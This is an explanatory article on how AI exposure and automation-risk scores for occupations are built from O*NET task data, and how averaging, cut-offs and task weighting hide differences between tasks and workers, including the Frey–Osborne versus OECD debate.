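# How average AI exposure scores for jobs and work activities hide differences between tasks

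## Occupations, work activities, tasks and the scores built on them

An AI exposure score estimates how much of a piece of work artificial intelligence could do or speed up. Researchers usually give each occupation one score, rank occupations by it, and compare the ranking with wages, schooling or employment. Officials who plan training programs and people choosing a career want to know whose jobs AI will change most, and most of them have time for little more than one number per occupation.

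Because the score is an average, two occupations can have the same score even if AI could affect their tasks very differently. For example, two occupations might both score 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one, AI could greatly speed up half of the tasks and do nothing for the rest. In the other, AI could help with every task, but only after somebody builds the right software. Workers in the first occupation might soon spend more of their time on the tasks that AI cannot help with, while workers in the second might notice nothing for years and then see all their tasks change at once.

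### From occupation to task, and from task to work activity

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, an occupational database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. The current release, 31.0, came out in August 2026 and has detailed data on 923 occupations and 18,838 task statements, about twenty per occupation. A task statement is a sentence about one thing that workers in the occupation do.

O*NET also groups tasks by kind, across occupations. Its analysts link task statements to 2,087 detailed work activities (DWAs). O*NET's *DWA Reference* places each DWA under exactly one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity under exactly one general activity. There are 332 intermediate activities and 41 general ones.

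| Level | Number in O*NET | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 923 | Adult Basic Education, Adult Secondary Education, and English as a Second Language Instructors |
| Task | 18,838 | Observe and evaluate students' work to determine progress and make suggestions for improvement |
| Detailed work activity | 2,087 | Evaluate student work |
| Intermediate work activity | 332 | Assess student capabilities, needs, or performance |
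| General work activity | 41 | Judging the Qualities of Objects, Services, or People |

A task can count toward more than one general activity. O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* also links the same teaching task to the detailed activity "Monitor student performance", which falls under "Monitor individual behavior or performance" and then under the general activity "Monitoring Processes, Materials, or Surroundings". According to O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs*, which links general to intermediate activities, the monitoring group also includes watching traffic, equipment and financial data, and the judging group includes evaluating patients, property and scholarly work.

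O*NET has 24,087 links between tasks and detailed activities, an average of eleven or twelve for each detailed activity and nearly six hundred for each general one. A study that gives each general activity one exposure score averages over all the tasks linked to it.

### How a task gets a score

The most widely used scores are those of Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania that appeared in a journal in 2024. They defined exposure in terms of time. A task counts as exposed if a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs for it at equal quality. "Equal quality" means that the person who receives the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. Raters sort tasks into four classes:

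- E0, no exposure: the LLM saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: the LLM alone, through a chat window, can halve the time.
- E2, exposure with added software: the LLM alone cannot halve the time, but a tool built on top of it could.
- E3, exposure with image capabilities: the time saving depends on the system being able to handle images. The paper merges this class with E2 in all its analyses.

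Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that the 50% threshold was somewhat arbitrary, but chose it because annotators could apply it easily and because they guessed that real savings would be smaller than estimated. For one set of ratings, human annotators, including the researchers, rated all the detailed work activities and some of the tasks, and the team calculated task scores from both. For the other, GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, rated every task directly.

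To get from classes to numbers, the researchers gave E0 a value of 0, E2 and E3 a value of ½, and E1 a value of 1. They called the result β (beta). An occupation's score is the weighted average of the β values of its tasks:

occupation score = w₁β₁ + w₂β₂ + … + wₙβₙ

The weights w add up to 1, and a task that O*NET marks as "core" to the occupation gets twice the weight of a "supplemental" one. Suppose an occupation has three core tasks, rated E1, E2 and E0, and two supplemental tasks, rated E1 and E0. Each core task then has a weight of ¼ and each supplemental task ⅛, so the score is ¼ + ⅛ + 0 + ⅛ + 0 = 0.5. An occupation with five tasks all rated E2 also scores 0.5.

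The core and supplemental labels roughly indicate how much each task matters, and the results are sometimes odd. For example, Eloundou and colleagues remarked that barbers came out with reasonably high exposure. Some later indices use each task's share of working time instead, including the one in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

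The 2023 paper reported that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. With an LLM alone, workers could do about 15% of all tasks much faster at the same quality, and with added software they could do so for between 47 and 56%. In the human ratings, the standard deviation of β was 0.37 among tasks but only 0.21 among occupation averages. Any averaging would cause some of that drop, but a table of occupations still looks much more uniform than the work it describes.

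The results also depend heavily on the weight of ½ for E2. The paper reports two other measures, which give E2 tasks no credit and full credit. By the human ratings, 3% of workers have more than half of their tasks exposed if only E1 counts. With full credit for E2, the share with at least half exposed rises to as much as 49%. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the weight, since it expresses how much a speed-up should count today when the software for it does not exist yet. They had seven openly available models rate 18,796 O*NET tasks, assuming a 2026 system that can browse the web and work in office software, and adjusted the scores to fit records of actual AI use. Their adjusted index had fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores at the ½ weight, but more when they counted only direct exposure. That seems a strong argument for reporting the classes separately, because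 a reader can't tell from a single β which classes produced it.

The age of the scores is also a problem. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, describe how policy studies still use the 2023 numbers, often without the limitations set out in the original paper. They also cite a replication in which three newer models applied the same rubric and produced average exposure levels that differed by a factor of 3.6, so the scores depend on which model does the rating.

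### Exposure, automation potential, adoption and job loss

Four quantities are easy to confuse here. For example, people often read an exposure score as the share of a job that AI will take over.

Eloundou and colleagues define exposure in terms of a worker who has AI to help. If a report that used to take an hour now takes thirty minutes, the task is fully exposed, even though a person still spends thirty minutes on it. They do not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that displaces them.

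Automation potential is the share of the work that AI could complete with no person involved. It can be close to exposure, but it need not be. When Eloundou and colleagues checked their own labels, they found that the software could do the core part or nearly all of most exposed tasks. However, the 2023 scores put general pediatricians at 48% exposure, which Mouchel and colleagues give as an example of a potentially overstated figure. It would be even less plausible that AI could do half of a pediatrician's work unattended.

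Exposure differs from adoption, which is actual use. The 2023 ratings class "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" as fully exposed. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the AI model Claude, agreed that an LLM could in theory speed the task up but had never observed anyone using Claude for it. Legal constraints, special software and the need for a human check can all keep people from using AI for a technically easy task. Exposure is still informative about use, since 97% of the tasks that Anthropic did observe fall into classes that the 2023 paper rated as feasible. But people may not use AI for many of the tasks rated as feasible. In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) criticize exposure measures for leaving out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how quickly adoption happens.

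An occupation with a high exposure score may shrink or grow. *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), by the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, explains that if AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy more of it. In the past, such growth in demand has contributed to net job growth even as machines took over tasks. Whether firms find it profitable to automate also depends on wages, which exposure scores do not include.

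### Where differences can hide

An average conceals differences among the things that go into it. With exposure scores this can happen in four places.

The most familiar difference is between tasks within one occupation. The adult-education instructors in the example above also adapt teaching materials to students' needs, plan activities, and teach individuals and groups. An LLM can plausibly draft an adapted worksheet in a minute, but running a classroom of adults who are learning to read would be harder for it. The occupation score combines both kinds of task.

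A work activity's score can also hide differences between its tasks. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, O*NET links the detailed activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" to both casino cage workers who cash checks and online merchants who send e-mail confirmations. The cage worker has to be there in person, while the merchant needs only a computer. Singulariki's *Execute sales or other financial transactions*, a page on an unofficial site that repackages O*NET data, lists 36 tasks in 21 occupations under this activity. The human annotators for the 2023 scores rated activities, mostly without knowing which occupations they belonged to, so some of the human task scores are activity scores applied to unlike tasks.

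Tasks are made up of steps, which O*NET does not list. For example, evaluating students' work to suggest improvements involves reading what a student wrote, remembering what that student could do last month, and choosing advice the student will act on. AI could be good at one of these steps and poor at another. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that some sub-tasks are easier to automate than others, and that later tasks may depend on earlier ones. Mouchel and colleagues tried to address this by having each model split a task into two to five parts and base its label on the part that takes the most time. This keeps a small, easy step from deciding the label, but the published score is still one number that does not show the separate parts.

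Finally, jobs with the same title differ from one another. O*NET has one list of tasks per occupation, so an instructor who marks essays that students send in from home gets the same score as one who teaches a literacy class in a prison. The differences are larger between countries. The ILO warns that workers with the same title can do quite different tasks in different countries, depending on how the economy is structured, how formal employment is and how much schooling people have. Researchers who apply American scores abroad are also applying the American task list.

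### The US government's exposure categories

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published AI exposure categories for occupations alongside its job projections for 2025–35. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) draw on five outside sources. The technology news site TechInformed reported that three of these compare AI capabilities with tasks or abilities, while the other two are based on recorded use of Claude and of Microsoft's Copilot.

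The bureau converted each source's scores into percentile ranks across occupations and took the median of each occupation's ranks. It then used a clustering procedure to divide the occupations into groups with low, moderate, high and very high relative exposure. The very high group has 206 occupations.

The bureau's calculation uses a single figure per occupation from each source, so it contains no information on how exposure varies among an occupation's tasks. Taking the median also hides how far the sources disagree. An occupation with ranks of 20, 45, 80, 85 and 90 has a median of 80, and so does one with ranks of 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82. The categories are relative, so they do not show the absolute level of exposure. "Very high" means high compared with other occupations, and an occupation could be in that category even if AI could do almost nothing for anyone.

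The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges most of these limitations. It warns that an exposure category does not estimate worker replacement, the probability of adoption or future productivity. It notes that the sources treat an occupation as a bundle of independent parts and ignore bottlenecks, the parts AI cannot do, which limit how much the whole job can speed up. It also says that the theoretical sources assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier, which is old for this field.

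The bureau's own projections support the warning about replacement. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the "very high" group, but the bureau expects employment of customer service representatives to fall 5% by 2035, a loss of 141,800 jobs, and employment of web developers to grow nearly 4%.

State agencies have begun to use the categories anyway. California's Employment Development Department welcomed them as another tool for workforce agencies and said it was working to combine measures like these with the state's employment data to monitor changes in the labor market. A coarse ranking may well be good enough for that, but an adviser would need the task ratings to tell a web developer which parts of the job AI is likely to change.

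## How an average hides the spread beneath it

How much an average conceals depends on how far apart the scores beneath it lie. The usual measure of this is the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Its square root is the standard deviation. When tasks fall into groups, such as occupations or work activities, the variance splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance within groups + variance between groups

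or, in symbols,

V = Σ f_g v_g + Σ f_g (m_g − m)²

Here V is the variance of all the task scores, m is their average, and Σ means "add up over all groups". For each group g, f_g is the fraction of all tasks that belong to it, m_g is the average score of those tasks, and v_g is their variance around m_g. The rule holds because a score's difference from m is its difference from m_g plus m_g's difference from m. Squaring this and adding up over all tasks cancels the cross terms, because the differences from m_g sum to zero within each group.

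A table of occupation scores contains only the group averages m_g. A reader can calculate the variance between groups from these averages, but not the variance within them.

Suppose two work activities each have ten equally long tasks, scored for automation potential. In activity A, all ten tasks score 0.5. In activity B, five tasks score 1 and five score 0. Both activities average 0.5, so the variance between them is zero. The variance within A is also zero. Every score in B is 0.5 away from the average, so the variance within B is 0.5² = 0.25. Each activity has half of the tasks, so the total variance is V = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.25 + 0 = 0.125. All of it lies within activity B, so the two averages don't show it.

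Even when two activities' averages differ noticeably, most of the variation in scores can lie within the activities. If all of A's tasks scored 0.7 instead, the averages would be 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, but the variance between the activities would be only 0.01 out of a total of 0.135, or about 7%.

In the 2023 human ratings, roughly a third of the variance lies between occupations and two thirds within them. This estimate comes from squaring the standard deviations, 0.37 among tasks and 0.21 among occupation averages, to get variances of 0.137 and 0.044. It is approximate because occupations have different numbers of tasks and core tasks get double weight. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), a study of UK Civil Service job adverts, reports a similar split, with 65% of the variance within roles.

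### What cut-offs do

Many studies choose a cut-off score, describe everything above it as "exposed" or "at high risk", and report how many tasks or workers that includes.

Suppose a firm will automate a task only if it scores at least 0.9. It could automate none of activity A and half of activity B. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would let it automate all of A, but still only half of B, as with any cut-off above 0. A reader who knows only that both activities average 0.5 can't predict either result.

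Counting the workers above an exposure cut-off raises the same problem, because people with the same job title do different things. Suppose the cut-off is 0.7 and a researcher gives every worker their occupation's average score. If an occupation averages 0.75, the researcher counts all its workers, even if half are at 0.9 and half at 0.6. If it averages 0.65, the researcher counts none of them, even if half are at 0.9 and half at 0.4. In both examples, half the workers should count.

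If the two occupations are equally large, the mistakes cancel. Both methods put half of all workers above 0.7, but the researcher who used averages included the people at 0.6 in one occupation and left out the people at 0.9 in the other. A correct national total is therefore weak evidence that a study has identified the right workers.

Finer data can raise or lower the count above a cut-off, depending largely on where the averages lie. The count tends to fall if many averages are just above the cut-off and to rise if many are just below it. In one well-known case, economists' estimate of the share of US jobs at high risk of automation fell from 38% to 9% once they looked at individual workers' tasks.

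Cut-offs also magnify small changes in the scores. Mouchel and colleagues used the 2023 ratings to count US workers in occupations that score above 0.5, varying the weight given to tasks that need additional software or image capabilities. Raising the weight from ¼ to the usual ½ increased the count from 10.5 million to 36.2 million, while the average score, weighted by employment, rose only from 0.25 to 0.35. Across all weights from 0 to 1, the count ranged from 5.5 million to 74.1 million.

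An index can have a lower average than another and still put more workers above a given exposure score. At the ½ weight, the version of Mouchel and colleagues' index that is not adjusted to usage records averages 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the 2023 scores. But it puts 39.0 million workers above 0.5, compared with 36.2 million.

*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* sorts roles into four groups by both the average and the spread of their task scores. Even with this finer classification, about a sixth of the roles lie so close to a boundary that a small shift in a cut-off would reclassify many of them.

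The exposure classes also use a cut-off of 50% time saved, so an occupation in which AI saves 45% of the time on every task scores 0. An occupation in which AI halves the time on a quarter of the tasks and does nothing for the rest can score 0.25. If all tasks are equally long, workers in the first occupation would save 45% of their hours and workers in the second 12.5%. The cut-off applies before averaging, so even a full list of task classes would not show this difference.

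### Weighting tasks by time

Tasks in real jobs take different amounts of time. Suppose B's five automatable tasks together take one hour in ten. Weighted by time, B's score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, although the task ratings are the same. If those five tasks took nine hours in ten, the score would be 0.9. A scores 0.5 in both cases, because each of its tasks scores 0.5.

In general, for an occupation or activity with n tasks,

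time-weighted score = ā + Σ (t_k − 1/n)(a_k − ā)

where the sum now runs over tasks, a_k is the score of task k, t_k is its share of working time, and ā is the simple average of the scores. The sum is positive if high-scoring tasks take more than an equal share of the time and negative if they take less. If time and score are unrelated, it is close to zero and the weights hardly matter.

O*NET asks workers whether a task is part of their job and, if so, how often they do it, on a seven-point scale, but it does not record how long tasks take. Its *Task Ratings* file lists the percentage of workers who gave each answer, with the sample size and standard error. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) turned these answers into estimated time shares, which they and Mouchel later used for their exposure index.

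Their method starts from the probability that a worker gives each answer, counting workers who do not do the task as answering "never". They assign each answer a number of occurrences per year, shown below with two alternatives they tried as a check.

| Answer | Main version | 365-day year | Compressed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yearly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quarterly | 4 | 6 | 2 |
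| Monthly | 24 | 52 | 5 |
| Weekly | 104 | 156 | 10 |
| Daily | 260 | 365 | 25 |
| Several times a day | 780 | 1,095 | 50 |
| Hourly | 2,080 | 2,920 | 100 |

Multiplying the probability of each frequency by the number of times a year it represents, then adding the results, gives the expected occurrences of the task per worker per year. If 80% of workers do a task, half of them weekly and half daily, this is 0.4 × 104 + 0.4 × 260 ≈ 146. Dividing by the total for all the occupation's tasks gives the task's share of occurrences, which equals its share of time only if every task takes equally long each time.

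The method covers seven tasks for farm labor contractors, who hire and supervise field workers. Supervising the workers counts for 24% of the total, paying their wages for 17%, and directing and transporting them to work sites for 6%. With equal weights, each task would count for 14%.

Bouquet and Sheffi grouped O*NET's occupations into 290 broader ones to match census data. The median occupation has 19 tasks. On average, an occupation's three largest tasks take about 31% of estimated working time, which they call labor input. If 19 tasks took equal time, any three would take 16%. The largest task averages 12% and the top five together 46%. When larger occupations count for more, the top three still take 29%.

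A few ratings can therefore have a lot of influence. If a rater changes three top tasks with a combined share of 31% from no exposure to direct exposure, the occupation's score rises by 0.31. In an occupation with 19 tasks, equal weights would give about half that rise. The same holds across the whole economy, because the largest 1% of tasks, about 85, account for 18% of labor input, and the largest 10% account for 61%.

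Even so, accounting for time shares changes total measured exposure surprisingly little. The table compares three ways to add up GPT-4's 2023 ratings. The task counts come from Mouchel and colleagues, and the shares of labor input and wages come from Bouquet and Sheffi.

| Class | Share of tasks | Share of labor input | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure | 45% | 43% | 34% |
| Direct exposure | 14% | 15% | 15% |
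| Exposure with added software or image capabilities | 41% | 42% | 51% |

With the usual ½ weight, the overall score is about 0.34 by task count, 0.36 by labor input and 0.41 by wages. The task counts cover a larger set of tasks, so the gap between the first two figures may not be meaningful. Long tasks seem to be about as exposed as short ones overall. Individual occupations could still score much higher or lower by labor input than by task count, and those differences would cancel in the total.

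Pay affects the result more than time does. Bouquet and Sheffi divided each occupation's wages among its tasks in proportion to the shares, so the last column reflects higher pay in occupations with many tasks that would need added software, not higher pay for particular tasks. Nearly two thirds of the labor input with no exposure is manual work, much of it in lower-paid occupations.

### How far to trust the time shares

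The biggest weakness is the assumption of equal duration, which Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge may give too little weight to rare but long tasks. When they recalculated the shares assuming that each occurrence of a non-routine task takes twice as long as a routine one, the original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new ones. When they assumed it takes five times as long, the figure was 56%. They think durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten, while the frequency values run from 1 to 2,080, so differences in frequency should matter more.

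That seems too optimistic for office work. Answering an e-mail takes a few minutes and writing an annual report can take weeks, a ratio far above ten. The test also gives all non-routine tasks the same multiplier, so it is not very informative about occupations where nearly every task is non-routine.

The task shares also depend on the numbers assigned to the frequency answers. The compressed scale gives almost the same shares as the main version, explaining 97% of the variation. The 365-day version explains only 67%, mainly because it gives more weight to weekly and monthly tasks. Both versions rank tasks in nearly the same order as the main version, with rank correlations above 0.9.

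A few unusual answers can also change an average a lot. If one worker in ten says "hourly", that adds 208 occurrences a year to the average, as much as if eight in ten had said "daily". This may be why farm labor contractors appear to pay wages 343 times a year. The standard error on that figure is 168, and the task's 17% share has a standard error of 7 points, so its place in the top three is uncertain.

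After dropping tasks with missing or unstable data and matching occupations to the census, Bouquet and Sheffi were left with occupations that make up 65% of US labor input and 61% of labor cost. O*NET's task lists are also incomplete and slow to change, so new kinds of work may have no time share.

Other ways of weighting tasks give different answers, and nobody has yet checked any of them against direct measurements of time across occupations. The shares correlate at only 0.31 to 0.38 with the core and supplemental labels behind the 2023 scores. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* assumes that adverts list the main duties first, and gives each task three quarters of the weight of the one before. In an advert with eight tasks, the median number, the first three get 64% of the weight, compared with 38% under equal weighting.

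Bouquet and Sheffi offer some indirect support for their weights. Using them, they find that occupations whose time is more concentrated in a few tasks pay about 6% more per standard deviation of concentration, after controlling for education, industry and routine work. With the other weights, the link disappears or reverses. This shows that the weights measure different things, but we can't tell from wages which set is closest to the hours people spend. Bouquet and Sheffi say the priority is to compare the weights with time-use surveys.

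### When the average is enough

The average is enough for some questions, such as when an employer only wants to know how many hours AI would save in total. If each score is the share of a task's time that AI would save, the total is the number of hours worked times the time-weighted average score. In a 40-hour week of equally long tasks, AI would save 20 hours for either activity A or activity B.

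This works because each score adds to the total in proportion to its size. An extra 0.1 on an hour-long task saves six more minutes, whatever the task scored before. Cut-offs and bottlenecks break this proportionality.

But the employer needs the right kind of score. An occupation with only directly exposed tasks scores 1 on the 2023 scale, which means only that AI could save at least half of the hours, whether 50% or 90%.

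The average also represents tasks well when they are alike, as in activity A, and it can be more reliable than the individual task scores. Suppose each task rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The error in the average of 20 equally weighted tasks then has a standard deviation of only about 0.2/√20 ≈ 0.045. These errors also add 0.04 to the variance of scores within each occupation, so some of the spread that a study finds among tasks may be noise. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the ratings share, so if a rater scores every task 0.2 too high, the average will also be 0.2 too high, however many tasks the occupation has.

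## Re-estimates of automation risk from workers' own tasks

Economists were arguing about averaged scores years before language models. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Three years later, economists in Germany used a survey of individual workers and estimated 9%. They attributed most of the gap to differences between workers with the same job title. Those differences exist, but they probably explain less of the gap than the economists thought.

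### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) and a group of machine learning researchers started by labelling 70 occupations by hand. They read each occupation's O*NET task list and job description, and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the tasks, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought all of its tasks were automatable, and otherwise a 0. They labelled only the occupations they were most confident about.

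They then had to extend the labels to the other 632 occupations in their data. They expected three kinds of work to resist automation for the next decade or two, and picked nine O*NET variables to represent them:

- Perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and working in cramped spaces or awkward positions.
- Creative intelligence: originality and fine arts.
- Social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

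Frey and Osborne trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the labels from these nine ratings. It then gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. To test the classifier, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations, compared its predictions with the labels of the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The best version scored 0.894 on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random automatable occupation above a random non-automatable one. A simpler linear model scored 0.827, and guessing would score 0.5.

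They classed an occupation as high risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7 and as low risk if it was below 0.3. In 2010, 47% of US workers were in high-risk occupations, 19% in medium-risk ones and 33% in low-risk ones.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2019) point out in *Digitalization and the Future of Work* that a score is strictly the probability that the experts would have called the occupation automatable. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that machines could do half of the job.

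Frey and Osborne wrote that their estimate covered what could technically be automated over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost, and they noted that their probabilities did not capture variation within occupations.

### Scoring workers instead of occupations

Other researchers soon applied the American scores to employment figures elsewhere and reported that 35% of jobs in Finland and 59% in Germany were at risk. They assumed that everyone with a given job title does the same work in every country.

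In *Putting Tasks to the Test* (2013), the economists David Autor and Michael Handel used a survey of American workers about their own tasks. They found that analytical, routine and manual tasks varied substantially within occupations as well as between them. The differences also predicted wages among workers in the same occupation.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, took this as their starting point. They used the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs among its members. It asks people how often they do things like selling, presenting, filling in forms and working with their hands. The estimate has five steps:

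1. Turn each worker's frequency answers into shares of working time, in effect assuming that every occurrence takes equally long.
2. Give each American worker a Frey–Osborne score. The data recorded only broad occupation groups, each of which can contain many of the 702 occupations, so a worker got every score in the group, with equal weights at first.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the score from 25 task measures and from characteristics such as education, literacy, income, gender and firm size.
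4. Compare each worker's prediction with the candidate scores, give more weight to the closer ones, and fit again, until the weights stop changing.
5. Predict a score for every worker, and count those at 0.7 or above.

The estimated share of US workers at high risk of automation was 9%. Arntz and colleagues then applied the US regression to workers in 20 other countries, and the average was again 9%. The share was lowest in Korea and Estonia, at 6%, and highest in Austria, Germany and Spain, at 12%. In Finland it was 7%, a fifth of the earlier estimate for that country.

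A country's average automation risk is a poor guide to the share of its workers above the cut-off. The Czech Republic averaged 44%, compared with 38% in both Spain and the US, but only 10% of its workers were above the cut-off.

Most of the differences between countries came from within occupation groups. Korea's high-risk share was 3.1 percentage points below the American share. Korea's mix of occupations alone would have raised its share by 0.6 points, so the gap came entirely from Koreans doing less automatable work than Americans in the same occupation groups. But these groups are broad, so some of the gap may be because Koreans and Americans hold different specific jobs within the same group.

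Arntz and colleagues reported that only 24% of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact, although Frey and Osborne had scored the occupation's automation risk at 98%. Retail salespeople had a score of 92%, but only 4% of them could do their jobs without either.

The bookkeepers are a good example of a hidden difference, since about a quarter of them do a different job from the rest. The retail example doesn't seem to show one. If 96% of salespeople work in groups or meet customers, an occupation average would reflect this accurately. The 92% may simply have been a bad score for the occupation.

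### Predictions that drift towards the middle

The regression could also have lowered the count regardless of differences between workers. It predicts the average score of people who gave similar answers, and averages are less extreme than the individual scores. This matters a lot here because Frey and Osborne's scores cluster near 0 and 1.

Suppose workers in two occupations give identical survey answers. One occupation scores 0.95 and has 60% of the workers, while the other scores 0.05 and has 40%. The regression predicts 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59 for every worker. The share of workers with a score above 0.7 falls from 60% to zero, although nobody has learned anything about how tasks vary within either occupation.

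The reweighting in step 4 should help by identifying each worker's most likely occupation. But if Arntz and colleagues applied the formula as printed, the weights can barely change. A candidate score that matches the prediction exactly gets at most 1.65 times the weight of one that is off by the full range from 0 to 1. Each worker's target would then stay close to the simple average of the scores in a broad group.

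Arntz and colleagues found that the two peaks in the distribution of automation risk had moved toward the middle, leaving few jobs at the extremes. They attributed this to variation in tasks within occupations. A regression with weak predictors would produce a similar distribution.

### Why the comparison starts at 38%

The drop from 47% to 9% therefore mixes the effect of new data and a new model with the effect of looking at individual workers. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017), in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, tried to separate the two by using one fitted model twice. When they gave it the median tasks of each occupation, 38% of US workers were at high risk. With each worker's own tasks, it was 9%. On this reckoning data and method account for 9 points of the 38-point gap between the original studies, and differences between workers account for the other 29. (The average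 US score of 38% in the 2016 paper is a coincidence.)

This is a much better comparison than 47% against 9%, because any drift towards the middle affects both runs. However, the drop is suspiciously large. If workers' scores were spread evenly on both sides of the score for their occupation's median tasks, at least half of the workers in each high-risk occupation would score above 0.7, and the total could not fall below 19%. For the total to be 9%, most workers in those occupations must score lower than the median tasks that are supposed to represent them.

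The use of medians probably explains this. For example, an occupation might have three hard-to-automate tasks, each done by a different third of its workers. The median time spent on each task is then zero, because most workers don't do it. The median profile therefore contains no hard-to-automate work and gets a high risk score, even though every worker does some.

Arntz and colleagues describe a very similar pattern in their 2019 paper, in which workers in seemingly automatable occupations specialize in different hard-to-automate tasks. They conclude that occupation-level studies overestimate automation potential. But in the example, an average would have worked. The average profile would include a third of each task, which adds up to as much hard-to-automate work as each person does. If the three tasks lower the score equally, the profile and the workers would score the same. So a good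 part of the 29 points could come from summarizing occupations by their medians, which the usual exposure scores don't do.

### Evidence from other models

Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023), in *The future of employment revisited*, directly tested the effect of the model. Around the end of 2017, they asked 35 experts (21 from machine learning and 14 from Austrian companies) whether technology would take over a significant part of the tasks in Austria's most common professions within ten years. They then matched the answers to survey data on individual workers in Austria and Germany.

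Estimating risk for individual jobs instead of whole occupations lowered the estimated risk, as Arntz and colleagues had said. But even when tasks could vary within an occupation, models that predict a yes or no, like Frey and Osborne's, put a much higher share of jobs at risk than models that predict a fraction, like the one Arntz and colleagues used.

This can happen with accountants, for whom about 63% of the experts said yes. A researcher who takes the majority view labels accountants 1, while one who takes the average labels them 0.63, which is below the 0.7 cut-off before any modelling starts. The choice makes little difference for bookkeeping clerks, because 93% of the experts said yes. Nobody knows which jobs are automatable, so we can't use this test to determine which kind of model is right.

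The strongest support for a low figure comes from an OECD study, Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training* (2018). They linked the original 70 hand labels to survey questions about the same kinds of bottleneck tasks. They also had detailed codes for 440 occupations, so they did not have to guess which occupation a worker belonged to. IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) reports their main result: about 14% of jobs in 32 countries had a probability of automation above 70%, equivalent to over 66 million workers.

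This 14% covers a different set of countries from the other two estimates, although people often place it between them. For the US, Nedelkoska and Quintini found 10%, almost the same as Arntz and colleagues.

| Study | What the model scored | High-risk share, US | High-risk share, all countries studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Occupations, from O*NET ratings | 47% | – |
| Arntz and colleagues (2017) | Occupations, from median survey answers | 38% | – |
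| Arntz and colleagues (2016) | Individual workers | 9% | 9% (21 countries) |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | Individual workers | 10% | 14% (32 countries) |

Nedelkoska and Quintini also scored 32% of jobs between 50% and 70%, so lowering the cut-off from 70% to 50% would raise the count from 14% to 46%. Many jobs may really be half automatable, or the survey questions may just predict the labels poorly. *Who is at risk of automation?* (Temizel, 2020), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, criticized Nedelkoska and Quintini for fitting their model to Canadian data without discussing how well it performed. Temizel looked for the country whose data fitted best, and still estimated 14% overall and 10% for the US.

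A German study by Dengler and Matthes, which Arntz and colleagues discuss in their 2019 paper, used no worker survey. Its researchers classified 8,000 tasks by hand as automatable or not, calculated the automatable share for about 4,000 occupations, and found 15% of German workers at high risk. That figure can't be due to a regression on workers' answers or to differences between workers in the same occupation, because the data included neither. Arntz and colleagues suggest that the 4,000 occupations are so narrow that they come close to individual jobs. Another possible reason is that a 70% share of automatable tasks differs from a 70% chance that experts would call the whole job automatable.

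So 47% looks too high as a count of jobs that machines could have taken over completely, since several different methods give much lower numbers. But the 9% figure doesn't measure how much averaging hides, because nobody has yet cleanly separated the effect of differences between workers from the effects of the choice of model, the use of medians and the definition of the score.

### Frey and Osborne's reply

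Osborne and Frey replied in *Automation and the future of work* (April 2018). They first objected that Arntz and colleagues had used workers' personal characteristics to predict automation. They wrote that, under this approach, a female taxi driver with a PhD is less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades.

They have a point about education, but hardly about gender. Assuming the regression has the usual logistic form, being a woman lowers a score of 0.75 by less than 0.01. A university degree lowers it to about 0.65, which is below the cut-off, compared with a worker who has little schooling and does identical tasks. Education may stand in for differences in tasks that the survey missed, but it is still odd to call the result a measure of what people do at work. However, Nedelkoska and Quintini left out demographic variables and got nearly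 the same US figure, so these variables can't explain most of the drop.

Osborne and Frey also doubted that tasks vary enough within occupations to explain such a gap. They argued that the job of a taxi driver or a cashier is essentially the same everywhere. This is plausible for cashiers, but the survey figures for bookkeepers suggest it is wrong for office work. Osborne and Frey asked the OECD to publish the spread of risk within each occupation, which would have settled much of the dispute. Two years later, Frey complained to the British magazine New Statesman (2020) that the OECD still had not shown the data behind its main argument.

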